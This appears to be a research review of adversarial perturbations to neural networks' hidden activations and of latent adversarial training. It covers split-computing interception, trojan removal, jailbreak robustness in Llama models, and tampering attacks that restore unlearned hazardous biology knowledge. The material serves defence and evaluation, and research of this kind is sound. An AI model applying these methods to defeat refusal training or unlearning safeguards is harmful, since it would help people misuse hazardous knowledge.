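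Multimodal models answer in free text, so evaluators have to decide which answers count as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a dog described as a bus, and a second language model judges the descriptions. The measured success rate then depends on whether the judge requires the word "bus" or also accepts "a vehicle on a road". If the judge accepts 40 of 100 descriptions of attacked images but also 10 of 100 descriptions of the clean ones, the attack accounts for about 30 percentage points of the 40% success rate. The benchmark's adversarially trained network needs the same correction.

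Small samples add more uncertainty. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, chance alone can move the rate measured on 100 images by ten points in either direction. With 1,000 images, the margin is about three points. Many published differences between hidden-layer attacks are smaller than ten points, so a test on 100 images could rank the attacks in the wrong order.

A provider can also replace the model between two tests. If researchers tried an output-based attack one month and a hidden-layer attack the next, an update might account for the entire difference in success rates. They can reduce this risk by using both attacks on the same images, alternating them within a short period, and repeating some of the first requests at the end to check whether the model has changed.

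## Experiments that perturb hidden activations directly

The attacks described so far all produce an altered input, whatever part the hidden layers play in finding it. Other experiments perturb the hidden activations themselves, which requires write access to the running network. For layer $j$ the search is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_j}\ \ell\big(h_j(x)+\delta,\ y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is again the output loss as a function of the layer's activation. The result measures how sensitive the later layers are to changes in what they receive. If they withstand every hidden perturbation that an altered input could cause, the network also withstands the altered inputs. The reverse doesn't hold. As Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, inputs generally can't produce every hidden state.

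### Budgets without a common scale

The size of a hidden perturbation is hard to interpret because activations have no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a perturbation of size 0.1 to the activations between those layers then has only a tenth of its previous effect. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that adjusts for the neurons' different ranges, but it made no clear difference to their results, and they found no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

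Researchers set the size limit for perturbations to hidden activations case by case. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) trains language models against such perturbations with a Euclidean norm limit of 2.0, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) does so with a limit of 6.0. The larger limit does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, because the models and layers differ.

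### Weak hidden layers in robust image models

Kumari and colleagues tied the hidden budget to something measurable. They attacked test images with PGD, recorded the largest change in any activation of layer $j$, and averaged over the images:

$$\epsilon_j \propto \operatorname{mean}_x\ \|h_j(x_{\text{adv}})-h_j(x)\|_\infty .$$

They then ran PGD on the activations within this budget. On every dataset tested, adversarially trained networks were less accurate under these attacks than under attacks on the image. Accuracy mostly fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

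Part of this gap follows from the budget. An image attack moves one activation by the largest amount and the rest by less, and only in combinations that the early layers allow. The hidden attack may move all of them by the full amount in any combination. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the hidden attack can reproduce most image attacks and also try many perturbations that no image attack could produce. Lower accuracy under the hidden attack is then almost inevitable, and only the size of the gap is informative.

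Their Latent Attack tries to exploit the weakness through the image:

1. Perturb the activation at one layer until the later layers misclassify it.
2. Alter the image, within the pixel budget, so that its activation comes as close as possible to the perturbed one.
3. Repeat from the altered image.

Step 2 uses the feature matching of Sabour and colleagues, but with a computed target instead of a guide image. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100 steps of PGD. Compared with only ten steps of PGD, it was slightly better on CIFAR-100 (22.87% against 23.01%) and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (47.46% against 47.41%). The attack's figures are for the best layer, which was always the first or second. An attacker who can change only the image therefore gains little from the weakness in the hidden layers, presumably because few images within the budget produce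 activations close to the damaging ones.

### Training against hidden perturbations

The finding was more useful for defence. Kumari and colleagues took adversarially trained networks and fine-tuned them for one to five passes through the data, adding a loss on perturbed activations:

$$\omega\,L(x+\delta,\ y) + (1-\omega)\,\ell\big(h_j(x)+\delta_j,\ y\big).$$

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's hidden activations during training. Its loss has two terms, weighted by $\omega$. The best $\omega$ was 0.2, which in the formula as printed gives the hidden-layer loss four times the weight of the other term. There were two controls: one continued ordinary adversarial training, and the other added random noise to the hidden layer. Robust accuracy was measured under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, with 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

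| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Random noise hardly helped, so the gain came from choosing the hidden perturbation adversarially. Most of the gain also seems to be real. When Croce and Hein re-tested the CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 49.12%, still five points above that of Mądry and colleagues' model. This comparison is approximate, because Mądry's model had not received the same extra fine-tuning. The training method probably matters, since Yu and colleagues had found a difference of less than 0.3 points when they trained a network's hidden features through auxiliary classifiers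 instead.

### Networks split between devices

In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends their activations to a server, which runs the rest, so an attacker could gain access to the activations. In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who intercepts this transmission and alters it unnoticed. They conclude that hidden features are more robust than inputs, the opposite of what Kumari and colleagues found.

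Their theoretical argument uses mutual information. $I(Y;T)$ is the number of bits that a layer's activation $T$ carries about the correct label $Y$. They define distortion as the label information present in the network's input but missing from the activation. With $T'$ for the activation of an attacked image $X_{\text{adv}}$, and $T_{\text{adv}}$ for an activation attacked directly, equal distortion means

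$$I(X_{\text{adv}};Y) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}) - I(Y;T') = I(X;Y) - I(X_{\text{adv}};Y) \ \ge\ 0,$$

since, on their assumptions, altering an image can't add information about its label. The directly attacked activation therefore keeps at least as much label information.

Suppose the clean image carries 3 bits of information, the attacked image carries 2.5, and the distortion is 1 bit in both cases. The activation then keeps 1.5 bits under the image attack and 2 bits under the hidden attack. The half-bit advantage of hidden features comes entirely from the information the image lost before it entered the network, which this measure of distortion leaves out. If a barely visible change leaves the image as informative as before, hidden features have no advantage under the theorem.

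Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a bottleneck, an added layer that compresses the activations before transmission. Of their ten attacks, four follow gradients, three use the model's scores and three use only its predicted class. They ran all ten on ResNet-152 with a bottleneck and three of them on all six networks. In every case, attacks on the image succeeded more often than attacks on the activations. However, the experiments used the same number as the distortion budget for pixels and for activations, which does not make the distortion equal.

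The table gives PGD's success rate on two networks, according to where the attack is applied. The attacks used ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly, and the larger perturbation budget is just under 4/255.

| Network and budget | Image | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG-16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
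| ResNet-152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Later layers were harder to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) similarly reports that deep bottlenecks were more robust than shallow ones. Narrowing the bottleneck helped only up to a point. Reducing it from 12 channels to 3 lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 77.47% to 70.01% and generally made the features easier to attack.

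A real attacker who intercepts activations would have little reason to stay within a perturbation budget. Nobody looks at the activations, so the attacker could replace them with those of another image unless the server checks for this. Encryption is a more direct obstacle. The system in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) encrypts activations before they leave the device, which makes it much harder to tailor a perturbation to them. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) also treats interception as a threat, but its attacker wants to reconstruct the user's image.

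### Can both results be right?

Kumari and colleagues use a larger budget at layers that an image attack disturbs more, while Zhang and colleagues use the same budget at every layer. Both results could therefore hold for the same network. Suppose an image attack with a pixel budget of 0.01 can move some activation by 0.2, but can move the one activation that decides the class by at most 0.1. Suppose also that the deciding activation must fall by 0.05 to change the class of one image, by 0.15 for a second and by 0.3 for a third.

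| Attack | Largest drop in the deciding activation | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| On the image, budget 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 of 3 |
| On the layer, budget matched to the measured displacement | 0.2 | 2 of 3 |
| On the layer, same number as the pixel budget | 0.01 | 0 of 3 |

The hidden layer is weaker than the image by the first standard and stronger by the second. The different budgets could also explain the opposite trends with depth, if a small change to the image grows as it passes through the layers. But the studies also differ in the networks they used. Kumari and colleagues' main finding concerns adversarially trained networks, while Zhang and colleagues used standard architectures and describe no such training. Testing every layer of the same networks with both budgets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of budget.

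Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, offers a possible unit for comparing attacks on inputs and activations, the number of bits the attacker controls. In a language model with 70 million parameters, dictating one output token (a word or part of one) required replacing about eight input tokens, but changing only a twenty-fourth of one token's activations. The numbers of bits controlled in the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other. Bits measure how many choices the attacker has, so the unit would need adapting for attacks limited by the size of a change. Fort also points out that some systems insert retrieved documents or encoded images into a language model as activations, which could give outsiders some control over those activations.

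### Latent adversarial training in language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, which an attacker can't change by a small amount. Activations are continuous, so developers can perturb them during training with ordinary PGD. They usually do this to protect against bad inputs. Casper and colleagues hope this training will also prevent failures that nobody has yet found an input for, and they state that their threat model doesn't include attackers with access to hidden layers.

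Experiments with latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden activations during training, had mixed results. On ImageNet, it gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks than training on perturbed images did. In text classification, it improved on perturbing word embeddings, the network's first representation of the text, by only about 1%. The experiments also tested whether it could remove trojans, which are behaviours that someone plants by poisoning the training data and activates with a trigger. In text generation, it removed them better than perturbing embeddings did on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were identical. Some runs of both methods made a trojan stronger.

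In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose hidden perturbations to elicit particular harmful behaviours rather than any error. They tested the trained models with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. On Llama-3-8B, the highest success rate among their attacks fell from 14.3% with ordinary refusal training to 6.8% with the new method, while the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The new method also perturbed embeddings during training, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to perturbing deeper layers. On Llama-2-7B, the method needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than a defence that searches for adversarial text during training, and it did as well or better on all but one measure.

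### Does internal access predict attacks through the input?

If perturbing hidden activations exposes the same weaknesses as adversarial inputs, evaluators could use it to anticipate input attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tests this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. It compares five input attacks with six that tamper with the model, two by perturbing embeddings or hidden activations and four by changing the weights. An attack succeeded if it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge.

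The success of embedding and hidden-layer perturbations correlated with that of the best input attack on the same model. Pruning the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text also gave useful predictions of that attack's success. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The evidence for a cautious upper estimate of input-attack success therefore comes from changing weights rather than perturbing activations.

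That estimate can also be very loose. One model scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best input attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. Another scored 34% after the best input attack and 57% after the best tampering attack, so it was more vulnerable than the first model to input attacks even though it looked safer under tampering.

Access to internals added some information. Che and colleagues predicted the worst input attack from three other attacks, and the explained variance rose from 0.77 to 0.82 when those three could include tampering attacks. Allowing tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack, which other input attacks predicted better. The 65 models are less varied than their number suggests, because 64 of them are eight checkpoints from each of eight training methods.

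The correlations were weaker for an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success, but there was only weak evidence that hidden-layer perturbations did. On nine further models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five input attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of a separate attack spread over several turns of conversation, but nine models are too few to establish either result.
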